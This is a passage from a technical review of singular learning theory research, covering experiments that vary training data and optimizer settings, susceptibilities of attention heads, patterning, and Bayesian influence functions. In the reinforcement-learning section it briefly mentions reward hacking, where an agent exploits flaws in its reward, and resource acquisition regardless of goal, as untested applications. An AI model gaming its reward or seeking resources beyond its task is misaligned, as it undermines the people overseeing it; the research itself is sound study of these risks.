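Matching an LLC curve to events in a training run can't show what caused either of them. Researchers get better evidence about causes by changing one thing, such as the learning rate or the mix of training data, and seeing what else changes. Several groups have done this while estimating the LLC, and two researchers at Timaeus have also used the theory to calculate which change to make.

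### Optimizer settings in an image classifier

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied SGD's learning rate, batch size and momentum, which is how much of each step carries over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. In most runs the training loss fell to about zero, so the LLC revealed differences between these networks that the loss did not.

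The theory gives a reason to expect this direction, though not the size of the effect. If SGD behaves like a sampler, higher learning rates and smaller batches raise its temperature, so each sample counts for less. In the earlier two-solution example, doubling the temperature delays the switch away from the simpler solution from about 4,170 samples to about 8,340. Momentum of 0.9 works roughly like a tenfold higher learning rate, because each gradient's effect adds up over later steps to about ten times its initial size. A noisier run should therefore stay longer with simpler solutions.

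The optimizer settings could have affected the LLC and accuracy separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a lower LLC made the networks more accurate. Curvature is another plausible explanation. Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle at a minimum with curvature above 2/η, because every step overshoots by more than the last. This explains why a high learning rate rules out sharp minima, without any Bayesian argument.

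Flatter minima can also lower the estimate without changing the true LLC. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the default temperature, nβ is about 4,600. At a localization of 10, a direction with curvature 0.02 contributes 0.45 to the estimate and one with curvature 0.002 contributes 0.24, although both should contribute 0.5. Separating the two explanations would require curvature measurements on the same networks, like those Hoogland and colleagues made for their regression model.

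### A general solution that gives way to memorization

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the data. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a version of the in-context regression task. Each sequence has 16 examples generated by a hidden rule, which is a list of eight coefficients. They drew the rules from a fixed set of size M and trained networks with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, plus one with an unlimited supply of new rules.

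A network can do this task in two ways. It can memorize the M rules and average them, weighted by how well each fits the examples. For any finite M, this gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it fails on new rules. The other way is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to the examples and pulls them slightly toward zero. This method doesn't depend on M and works on any rule. The two methods differ most at the start of a sequence, because fewer than eight examples can't determine eight coefficients. As M grows, their predictions converge.

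Other researchers had already found that fully trained transformers end up close to one method or the other depending on M, and that at intermediate values the network seems to approach ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues confirmed this. At intermediate M, the loss on new rules falls and then rises as training continues, a pattern they call transient ridge.

To trace the networks' paths through training without assuming these two methods in advance, they also recorded every network's predictions at every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences and looked for the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction matched the difference between ridge regression and memorization. As M increased toward the threshold, the paths bent further toward ridge regression before turning away. The first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions.

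Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence with the free energy formula. Ridge regression has a higher loss than memorization but a lower LLC, because memorization has to store the rules. For example, if memorizing raises the LLC by 20 and lowers the loss by 0.01 for one value of M, the posterior would switch to it at about 19,800 samples. With more rules to store, memorizing might raise the LLC by 40 and lower the loss by only 0.005, because the two methods predict more similar answers. The switch would then come at about 91,400 samples. With enough rules, it would not come within the training run. With very few rules, memorizing lowers the loss a lot and raises the LLC only a little, so the ridge regression stage would not appear.

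One trade-off covers all three outcomes. Carroll and colleagues then estimated the LLC of the competing solutions and report that the estimates support the explanation. Others had already observed the phenomenon, so they did not predict it. The LLC measurement was the real test, because it could have refuted the explanation by showing that memorizing was the simpler solution at intermediate M.

Similar results have other explanations. In a related classification task, networks also learn to use the examples in the sequence and later rely on memorized labels instead. Nguyen and Reddy proposed a simple model in which the network learns to use the examples faster than it memorizes labels, and regularization later removes the ability to use them. Chan and colleagues proposed that using the examples is more accurate at first, for rare classes, and that memory becomes more accurate once the network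 has seen more of each class. Carroll and colleagues regard their own explanation as more general and possibly compatible with these. But if gradient descent finds ridge regression sooner, the two solutions would appear in the same order even without any preference for simplicity.

### Grokking

In grokking, the network moves in the opposite direction, first memorizing its training data and generalizing only much later. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues studied this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They work in Pisa, London, Oxford and Dresden, outside the groups that built the program, although they used Timaeus's software. Their networks learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock with p hours, where p is prime. Each network has one hidden layer of K units, and each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs.

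They derived the LLC of these networks exactly. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c² leaves the output unchanged, so one of the 3p directions is free. If the units are in general position, meaning that they have no special relations to each other, and there aren't too many of them, then

λ = ½·K·(3p − 1)

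Cullen and colleagues varied p and K and found that the final estimated LLC rose linearly with each, as the formula predicts. This is a weak test, because a method that merely counted weights would also show the linear pattern. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, which is within 0.6% of half the number of parameters (81,408). The result does suggest that wide networks don't use the same solution as narrow ones and leave their other units idle, since their LLC would then not grow in proportion to their width.

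The formulas are less helpful for comparing memorization with generalization. For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues treat the incoming weights as frozen at their random starting values and obtain an LLC between ½·p·(2p − 1) and ½·p·K. For the same network, this is about 2,800 to 27,100, far below the 80,896 for the generalizing solution. Taken literally, the formulas imply that grokking raises the LLC, whereas Cullen and colleagues argue that grokking lowers it.

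The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only the outgoing weights. Cullen and colleagues also call the second a generic reference value, which a trained network could fall below by using fewer distinct units. To get below 27,100, it would need to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units, but the measured LLC grows with width, which suggests that networks use most of their units. The claim that grokking lowers the LLC therefore depends on the measured curves.

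Those curves are averages over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on held-out sums stayed low for a long time. The LLC, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported a similar pattern in 2023. A measurement on training data that tracks performance on unseen data would be valuable for alignment because the unseen cases are often the ones that matter.

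However, the trace of the Hessian tracked the transition just as well. It stayed close to the LLC until the end of grokking, and both peaked before held-out accuracy rose. They separated only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think weight decay was still simplifying the network at that point while making the remaining directions steeper. The difference appeared too late to help detect the change in behaviour.

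Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of p, K, learning rate and weight decay. They report that the LLC curves correlate with how severe the grokking is under each setting. The settings could affect both, so this evidence is again only correlational. They don't treat training steps as extra samples, and they say that their theory ranks the solutions but doesn't explain when SGD moves between them. As with the list-sorting transformer, the free energy formula doesn't explain why the network goes through the solution with the higher LLC first.

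*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also estimates the LLC during grokking, in a small network learning addition modulo 53, with one random seed, nβ = 2 and a localization of 5. At those settings, a direction with curvature 2.5 contributes only half of what it should to the estimate. LLC curves from different grokking studies can be compared by shape but not by level.

### Replacing loss with regret

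To carry the theory over to reinforcement learning, which has no likelihood, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues change the quantity being minimized in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with regret, which is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action. They then use an older idea from control theory and treat exp(−regret) as if it were a probability. After n episodes, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to

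prior(w)·exp(−n·G(w))

where G(w) is the regret estimated from those episodes.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines what data it sees. To estimate the regret of another policy from the same data, Elliott and colleagues multiply each episode's regret by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. If the other policy is twice as likely to take each of the three actions in an episode, that episode counts eight times as much. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the ratio can be calculated without knowing them.

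Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula still holds with regret in place of loss. The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This is true if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. A lottery would break the condition, because a ticket worth 1 on average could pay 10, giving that episode a regret of −9. They credit Edmund Lau with finding an error in their first version of this condition.

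A second condition limits how noisy the regret estimates can be. The first condition implies it at the best policies, but it has to be checked at worse ones. This is a gap in the theory, because the agent is supposed to pause at these worse policies during training.

They predict from the formula that regret should drop suddenly between plateaus and that the LLC should rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen sudden drops in reinforcement learning, so the LLC prediction is the more informative test.

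In the experiment, a mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid to reach a piece of cheese. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every extra step. In a fraction α of the episodes the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers and learns by REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. There are only 14,520 possible positions, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98:

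| Policy | What the mouse does | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 (5.7) |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 (47.0) |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) |

At each change of policy, the regret dropped and the LLC rose, both sharply, so the second prediction held. Elliott and colleagues had chosen these values of α and γ because they produced both transitions most often. In every run, the LLC then fell gradually under the third policy, while the regret barely changed. The theory is compatible with this decline, and with the falls that Hoogland and colleagues found, but the decline was not one of the two predictions.

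The early plateaus may be saddle points instead of minima, as in the older explanation of stepwise learning in linear networks. Near a saddle, the sampler can slide downhill, which lowers the estimate. This would make the early policies look simpler than they are and exaggerate the rise. Elliott and colleagues list this as a pitfall and chose their settings to avoid it. The three means differ so much that this error probably doesn't account for the whole rise.

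They also varied α and γ over 12 combinations, with 14 or 15 seeds each. A higher γ delayed the second policy, which makes sense because wasted steps then cost less. At γ = 0.99 with α at 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped the second policy entirely. The number of gradient steps before the second policy appeared fitted the formula

steps ≈ −180 + 688·α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

to within about 9%. This formula is a statistical fit and does not come from the theory. Part of it also goes against what Elliott and colleagues expected. They reasoned that a larger α gives the agent more incentive to leave the first policy, but in the fit a larger α makes it leave later.

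According to the theory, the posterior should switch when n/log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. The LLC differs by about 98 between the first two policies. Moving up or left at random wastes about four steps on the way to the corner, which raises regret by at least 0.02 when γ is 0.98 and α is 0.6. The switch should therefore come after about 50,000 episodes at most. Each gradient step uses at least 9,600 episodes, so the switch should come within about six steps, while the fitted formula gives about 990.

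The theory therefore seems to be right about the order of the policies but wrong about the timing by a factor of more than 100, at least if episodes are counted as samples, as Elliott and colleagues suggest. The terms the formula leaves out could explain the difference, as Vaintrob argued they might in large networks, or gradient descent could be slow to find the second policy.

The result bears directly on the coin example from the start of the report. If training stops while the mouse is following the second policy, the agent looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner and fails in most other cases. Elliott and colleagues point out that the Bayesian posterior can favour a simpler, wrong policy for as long as its advantage in LLC exceeds n/log n times its extra regret. They suggest that the same reasoning could apply to reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in its reward,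 and to the tendency to acquire resources whatever the goal is, but they have not tested either. Estimating the LLC also took a lot of compute, about five GPU hours per checkpoint compared with about three for a whole training run.

### Patterning: calculating the change in the data

The clearest test of the fourth prediction, about steering, comes from Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*. They collect the susceptibilities of a network's parts, their responses to changes in the data, in a table χ. For small changes

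change in structure = χ · change in data

To get a desired change in structure, the method inverts the relation between data weights and responses. Suppose one unit of extra weight on repeated phrases raises one attention head's response by 2, and one unit of extra weight on computer code raises another head's response by 0.5. Raising the first response by 1 then takes half a unit of extra weight on repeated phrases, and raising the second by 1 takes two units on code. In a real network, many data changes would produce the same result, and the method picks the smallest one.

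**Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit.** Wang and Murfet first applied this to the language model with 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They measured how each of its 16 attention heads responds to each token in part of the training data. One direction accounts for about 96% of the variation in these responses. The second accounts for only about 2%, but it links repeated sequences in the text with the heads of the induction circuit. According to the calculation, giving more weight to tokens at one end of this second direction should make the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight should delay or prevent it.

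They trained new networks in which the strongest of these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as normal, with four networks for each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed sooner and ended up stronger. Networks with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. These results agree with the prediction.

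The intervention also had side effects. Removing the tokens somewhat changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. When Wang and Murfet compared one network from each group on ordinary text, the one with normal weights had the lowest loss.

The only comparison group was networks trained with normal token weights, so the experiment didn't test a simpler rule for choosing tokens. Because an induction head helps only when text repeats, one such rule would be to give extra weight to every token that completes a pair seen earlier in the passage. This takes almost no compute and would probably also make the circuit form sooner. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify the right tokens, but not that they identify better ones than a simple rule would, or that anyone needs them for this purpose.

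In two side experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the training data by hand. In one, they shortened runs of spaces, and the network no longer organized its responses to spaces by the length of the run. In the other, they turned half of all closing braces into runs of up to 50, and the network organized its responses to braces in a similar way. These edits targeted other structures, so they aren't a control for the induction experiment, but they show that a sensible guess about the data is sometimes enough to change the structure a network develops.

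**Choosing between two rules.** The second experiment is harder to explain by common sense alone. Small transformers learn to say whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two numbers are equal. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

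Both rules reach zero loss, so according to the theory the rule with the lower LLC should win. Wang and Murfet measured how each of 1,024 training strings affects the LLC of networks that had learned each rule, and looked for strings that raise one LLC more than the other. They found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two too many parentheses of one kind, and their closing parentheses tend to run ahead of the opening ones. These should raise the LLC of the counting rule. Wang and Murfet generated many more strings of each type, put them in place of other incorrect strings, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

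| Training data | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | Rises for the nesting rule, barely changes for the counting rule | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Falls for both rules, much more for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned to count, as predicted. This is the strongest result in the program's training experiments, because the researchers calculated how the data affects the LLC, measured that effect and then found the predicted change in behaviour in newly trained networks.

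The "almost equal" strings pushed networks toward the nesting rule, as predicted, but they made the nesting rule simpler instead of making the counting rule more complex, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that their relation holds only for very small changes, and this one replaced about two-thirds of the incorrect strings. The difference between the two rules' LLCs still moved in the predicted direction, so the link between LLC and learned rule held, but the calculation of how data affect the LLC failed.

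Wang and Murfet also made some of the choices themselves. Among the strings predicted to favour nesting, the most extreme were correct strings with no pattern they could interpret, so they used incorrect strings that were almost as extreme and easier to describe. Someone who saw the two types of string might also have guessed their effects without any theory. An "almost nested" string looks fine until its last two characters, but its count is wrong, so training on it rewards counting. An "almost equal" string goes out of order for much of its length while its count is off by only two, so training on it rewards checking the order. However, this explanation came after the susceptibilities had picked out the strings, which counts in the method's favour. A control that replaced the same number of strings with random incorrect ones would show how much of the shift came from the choice of strings.

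Both experiments assume that SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis that their results support. They changed the data once, before training began, but they eventually aim to adjust it continuously as structure forms.

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. Training the language model takes about 15 million forward passes, each processing one sequence, while computing the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Most of the difference arises because each sequence needs 19,200 passes, one for each combination of 16 heads, 4 sampling chains and 300 draws. Wang and Murfet expect the method to scale well, because the computation for training grows with the square of model size, while the computation for measuring a fixed set of sequences grows only in proportion to model size.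 But the induction experiment needed a measurement for every training token, and larger models train on more tokens, so its computation relative to training would stay about the same or rise with the number of heads. They propose training a model to predict the susceptibilities with less computation, and changing the data only during the critical parts of training.

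## Measuring parts of a network: attention heads, susceptibilities and the influence of data

Patterning starts from measurements of single attention heads. The third prediction is that an estimate made on one part of a network reveals what that part does. Most of the evidence comes from the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, which has 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

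### The refined LLC

The refined LLC is the ordinary LLC with only the weights v of the chosen component free to move. The loss can also be an average over any data distribution q′, not just the training data. The estimator changes accordingly:

refined LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss on q′ of the sampled settings of v − loss on q′ at w*)

The refined LLCs of the parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole. With the loss (u + v)², the whole model has λ = 1/2. Freezing v at zero leaves u², which also has λ = 1/2, and freezing u at zero gives the same value, so the parts sum to 1. Refined LLCs are therefore useful for comparing components, but not for dividing up a network's total.

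Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed all 16 heads through training. They first classified the heads without using this coefficient. Two heads attend to the previous token, one to the current token, and two are induction heads. They called the other 11 multigram heads, because removing one mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with other tokens in between.

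The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues clustered the curves algorithmically, the resulting groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, the multigram heads with higher final values had memorized more multigrams, and the heads with the lowest values followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. The theory leads us to expect this, since storing a long list takes more information than storing a rule for copying.

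This is good evidence that heads with different functions develop differently, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence that a head's curve reveals its function, because the function labels came from attention patterns and ablation. Someone with only the curves could group the heads but couldn't tell what each group does.

Wang and colleagues ran a more specific test by changing the data. Because code often repeats variable names and syntax, they expected the induction heads to have higher refined LLCs on code than on the training data, and heads that store multigrams rare in code to have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on the training data, but head 1:6 had a much higher value than 1:7 on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. They then removed each head and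 looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and special characters. This supports the inference, although the evidence comes from reading selected examples.

### The multigram circuit

Hoogland and colleagues had seen that the two-layer model behaves like a one-layer model early in training and begins to diverge from it around stage LM3. Wang and colleagues suspected that the layers were starting to work together on multigrams that a single layer can't handle, and that this might push out simpler ones. To look for this, they generated text with a trained one-layer transformer and estimated each head's refined LLC on it. Such text contains only the patterns that one layer can learn, so the estimate tracks how much a head has learned about simple patterns.

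During LM3 this estimate began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. A decline was easy to explain for previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which took on other roles. It was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads, because ablation showed them predicting multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer. They call the resulting arrangement the multigram circuit, and checked it in three ways:

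- **Mean ablation** replaces a head's output with its average. At the end of training, doing this to head 0:7 harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which is also the specialty of head 1:5. At step 8,500, it had harmed a different set of multigrams.
- **Path patching** replaces the output of some heads only where one later head reads it. On sentences with nested parentheses, cutting the first-layer multigram heads off from head 1:5 in this way raised the loss, and this effect appeared when the hypothesis said it should. With unnested parentheses, it made little difference by the end of training.
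- **Composition scores** measure how much a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers started to rise together in stage LM4.

None of these checks uses the LLC, and path patching could easily have shown no effect. The evidence for the circuit is strongest for head 1:5 and nested brackets. For the other multigram heads, it is mostly the composition scores and some examples of multigrams that moved from one layer to the other.

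### Susceptibilities, step by step

The refined LLC gives one number for each head and dataset. Susceptibilities give more detail, showing how each head responds to each kind of data, or even to each token. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. Here the data distribution takes the place of the field.

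First, one samples settings near the trained network. For each setting of a component C, one records φ, the amount by which the overall loss exceeds the trained loss when only C's weights have moved. Then one imagines replacing a small fraction h of the training data with data of another kind. The local posterior shifts slightly, and the average of φ changes with it. The susceptibility is the rate of this change:

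χ = (1/nβ) · d(average φ)/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the training data and L′ the loss on the new data. The right-hand side follows because the shift multiplies each setting's weight by exp(−nβ·h·(L′ − L)). Settings that do badly on the new data count for less. If they are also the settings with a high overall loss, the average of φ falls. The formula needs only samples from the original posterior, so nobody has to retrain the network.

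In an invented example of the calculation, the training data are half prose and half code, and a researcher takes three samples for each of two heads, A and B. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Sample | Rise on prose | Rise on code | Rise overall (φ) | Code minus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
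| B3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The covariance is the average product of the last two columns minus the product of their averages. For head A it is 10/3 − 2·1 = 1.33, so A's susceptibility to more code is −1.33. For head B it is −5/3 + 1·1 = −0.67, so B's susceptibility to more code is +0.67. Shifting the data toward prose instead reverses the signs of both susceptibilities.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict that data, which they call expression, and a positive value as a sign that the head works against it, which they call suppression. The example shows a difficulty with the second interpretation, because head A has a susceptibility of +1.33 to prose even though damaging it makes the prose loss worse, just by less than the code loss. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before analysing their data, so a positive value in their results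 can likewise mean only that the head helps less than usual.

### What susceptibilities found in the small model

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities in the 3-million-parameter model for 20,000 individual tokens from each dataset. This gave a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most.

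The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others, and in the data it gave repeated sequences and word endings opposite signs. The same separation appeared in four networks trained from different starting points. If the signs of the heads were random, the correct two of the eight heads in one network's second layer would be separated from the rest about once in 128 tries. Attention patterns and ablation had already identified the circuit, so this was a real test of the method, which it passed. The third component was partly related to brackets, but less clearly. Ablation had linked three of its five positive heads to bracket matching.

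As in the patterning study, the first component accounts for nearly all of the variation. It is almost uniform across heads, and Baker and colleagues connect it with finding word boundaries. Later work in the program suggests that a balance of expression and suppression may be fundamental to how networks compute.

Some of this uniformity may come from the estimator. One of its terms multiplies the head's average φ by a token's average change in relative loss when *all* the network's weights move, and this second factor is the same for every head. Once the researchers rescale the columns to equal spread, the term looks the same in every column, and it could produce a large uniform component even if the heads had little in common. Calculating each covariance entirely from the head's own samples would show how much of the component remains.

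The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. Following the refined LLC study, Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a localization of 300. At those settings, localization halves the contribution of a direction with curvature 10. Directions with much smaller curvature contribute roughly in proportion to their curvature, so the estimate behaves partly like the Hessian's trace.

Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation token by token. For two heads and two kinds of data, they found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they removed the head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. It also counts against using the sign of a token's susceptibility to tell whether the head helps or opposes that token, because removing a head that helps with a token should raise that token's loss.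 The two methods give similar results for which heads work together, but not for which tokens a head matters for. This could be because susceptibilities involve small changes to the weights, while ablation removes the head completely.

The measurements were also expensive. The token-level susceptibilities for four networks took about 800 GPU hours. Baker and colleagues report spending around $2,000 on a single checkpoint of a model with 410 million parameters, and around $5,000 on a checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion.

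### Watching the responses develop

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated the same 16 numbers per token at several points in training and plotted them with UMAP, which places points close together when they are close in a high-dimensional space. The tokens formed a long, thin shape that developed stripes for different types of token, such as word endings and numbers, and thickened as the induction circuit formed. Among tokens that complete a repeated sequence, the second component's share of the variation rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, a period that includes stage LM4.

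They also found an unexpected fin made of spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out in the fin had more spaces before them on average, which suggests that the network tracks the length of the run. Average susceptibilities, calculated without UMAP, also varied with that length. They acknowledge that they have no complete account of how the network would do this, and the embryology study reports no ablation of the heads involved. Wang and Murfet's experiment with shortened runs of spaces confirms that the structure depends on the data, but it also relied on susceptibilities, so it doesn't show that the network uses a count of spaces in its predictions.

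UMAP can distort distances and make groups look more separate than they are, so the embryology study relied on large-scale patterns and checked that the fin stayed separate under a different UMAP setting. All four networks developed a similar overall shape. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, probably makes the fin more prominent because it often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

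Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters, and replaced visual grouping with an algorithm. They took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and linked each one to those with the most similar susceptibilities. They then searched for clusters with low conductance, meaning that only a small share of a cluster's links lead outside it. They removed each cluster they found and repeated the search, which gave 510 clusters.

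Some clusters separate uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk that marks italics. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names that follow a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write the labels and then reviewed them by hand. They judged that in most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

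Their theory of why clusters form breaks the data distribution into modes, which are patterns linking contexts to the tokens that follow. A token's susceptibility is a sum of the network's responses to each mode, weighted by how far that mode explains the token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore lie close together. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, so the clusters fit this theory but don't test it closely.

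Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M, a larger model of the same family. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. By this measure, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The autoencoder works on activations and the clusters come from changes to weights, so the overlap is evidence that both reflect something real.

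However, many clusters contain only one repeated token, such as a left bracket in one kind of context. A feature that responds to every left bracket could match such a cluster without distinguishing that context. The match rate for clusters formed from token identity alone would be a useful baseline. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into their match rate, because several autoencoder features can be active on one token, while their method puts each token in at most one cluster.

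The clusters also stayed cohesive when Gordon and colleagues recalculated susceptibilities in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance stayed well below 1, whereas random groups scored about 1. This is a weak test, because any sensible grouping of tokens would probably score better than a random one. Clustering directly in the larger models gave only 241 to 358 clusters, even though larger models should have learned more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling is harder and distances are noisier in more dimensions, and because responses to more modes blur the groups.

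### Tracing behavior to training examples

The same covariance can link two pieces of data instead of a component and a dataset. Influence functions, an older statistical tool, estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(train)

where the g's are the gradients of the two losses and H is the Hessian. In a singular model H has no inverse, and in a large one nobody can compute it directly. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the formula with −Cov(training loss, test loss), taken over samples near the trained network.

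Along a single direction with curvature h, where the two gradients are a and b, the classical formula gives −a·b/h, which is infinite when h = 0. The covariance gives −a·b/(nβh + γ), which stays finite because of the localization γ. In practice, users of the classical method also add a small constant to the Hessian, and for a quadratic loss the two fixes are equivalent. SLT therefore has something to add where the loss is far from quadratic, because the Bayesian version should differ most there.

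Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best classical versions, scales better with model size and works on models with billions of parameters. It doesn't need an approximate Hessian, which can take a lot of computation to build for a large model. But it has to calculate the loss of every example of interest at every sampled setting of the weights. With 400 samples and 100,000 training examples, that is 40 million forward passes for a single checkpoint. The method is also sensitive to the sampler's hyperparameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has since used the localized method, again with SGLD.

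In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) use SLT to predict that, if learning happens in stages, the influence of one example on another should change during training, with sharp peaks at transitions and even changes of sign. An example about canaries might at first help a network with sparrows, because both are birds, but hurt once the network has to tell them apart. They confirmed the prediction by calculation and experiment in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and found that influence between tokens in language models changed in line with known stages. The language-model result is retrospective, like the earlier matches between the LLC and stages. Classical influence would also vary between checkpoints, since gradients and curvature both change, so the important test is whether it would miss the peaks and sign changes.

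### Networks trained on physical data

Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities outside language. In their first experiment, a transformer with 15 million parameters generated 16 × 16 grids in which each site is filled or empty. The grids come from a percolation model, which fills each site with probability h and keeps only the grids with a connected path from bottom to top. The training data mixed values of h from 0.35 to 0.6. A site is critical if the path would be impossible unless that site were filled. Critical sites contributed more to the susceptibility at small h, and from this they inferred that networks would learn to make connected paths more easily from sparse grids.

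They then retrained the network on data weighted toward small or large h. As predicted, the networks given more sparse grids learned to generate tall connected clusters faster. Three other measurements, based on the loss and its gradients, needed less compute but didn't predict this as clearly, although one showed a similar pattern. Counting critical sites might have worked as well, since sparse grids leave fewer alternative paths and probably contain more of these sites, but Hitchcock and colleagues didn't compare their method with such a count.

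In the second experiment, on the network that simulates colliding grains, Hitchcock and colleagues shifted the data toward states with larger total collision forces and measured how the attention heads responded. The susceptibility changed from positive to negative during training, just as the error on colliding grains fell rapidly. The same measurement on the whole network stayed flat. This favors Murfet's view that changes in large networks will be visible only in their parts, though here the collision error alone was enough to measure the capability.

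These authors are partly outside the original group. Hitchcock did the work at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which helped fund it. His four co-authors are at CSIRO, Melbourne and Monash University. But he had earlier written the sampler benchmark with Hoogland, and he now works at Resolution, founded by researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. The study shows that scientists in another field find the method useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

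### How well the third prediction holds

The multigram circuit is the best support for the third prediction, because researchers used a refined LLC to find a possible role that nobody had identified, which ablation and path patching then confirmed. The grouping of heads by type and the recovery of the induction circuit also agree with independent tests, but in those cases the researchers already knew the answer. Retraining confirmed the percolation result, but that result is about the choice of data, not the role of a component.

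The spacing fin has the least independent support. Researchers found it through a visual grouping, and the later measurements that agree with it all come from susceptibilities. The Pythia-14M clusters have more support because an algorithm found them and half of them match features from another method. However, they group tokens, and Gordon and colleagues don't identify which heads produce each cluster or test any cluster by ablation. The reading of individual tokens as expressed or suppressed did worse, because ablation didn't support it where Baker and colleagues compared the two.

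The prediction has therefore held in a limited form, for attention heads in one small architecture. Refined measurements can sort heads into groups with different functions and point to places worth investigating. Researchers still need ablation or a similar method to find out what each group does.

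## Billion-parameter language models: what the program reports and what an outside test found

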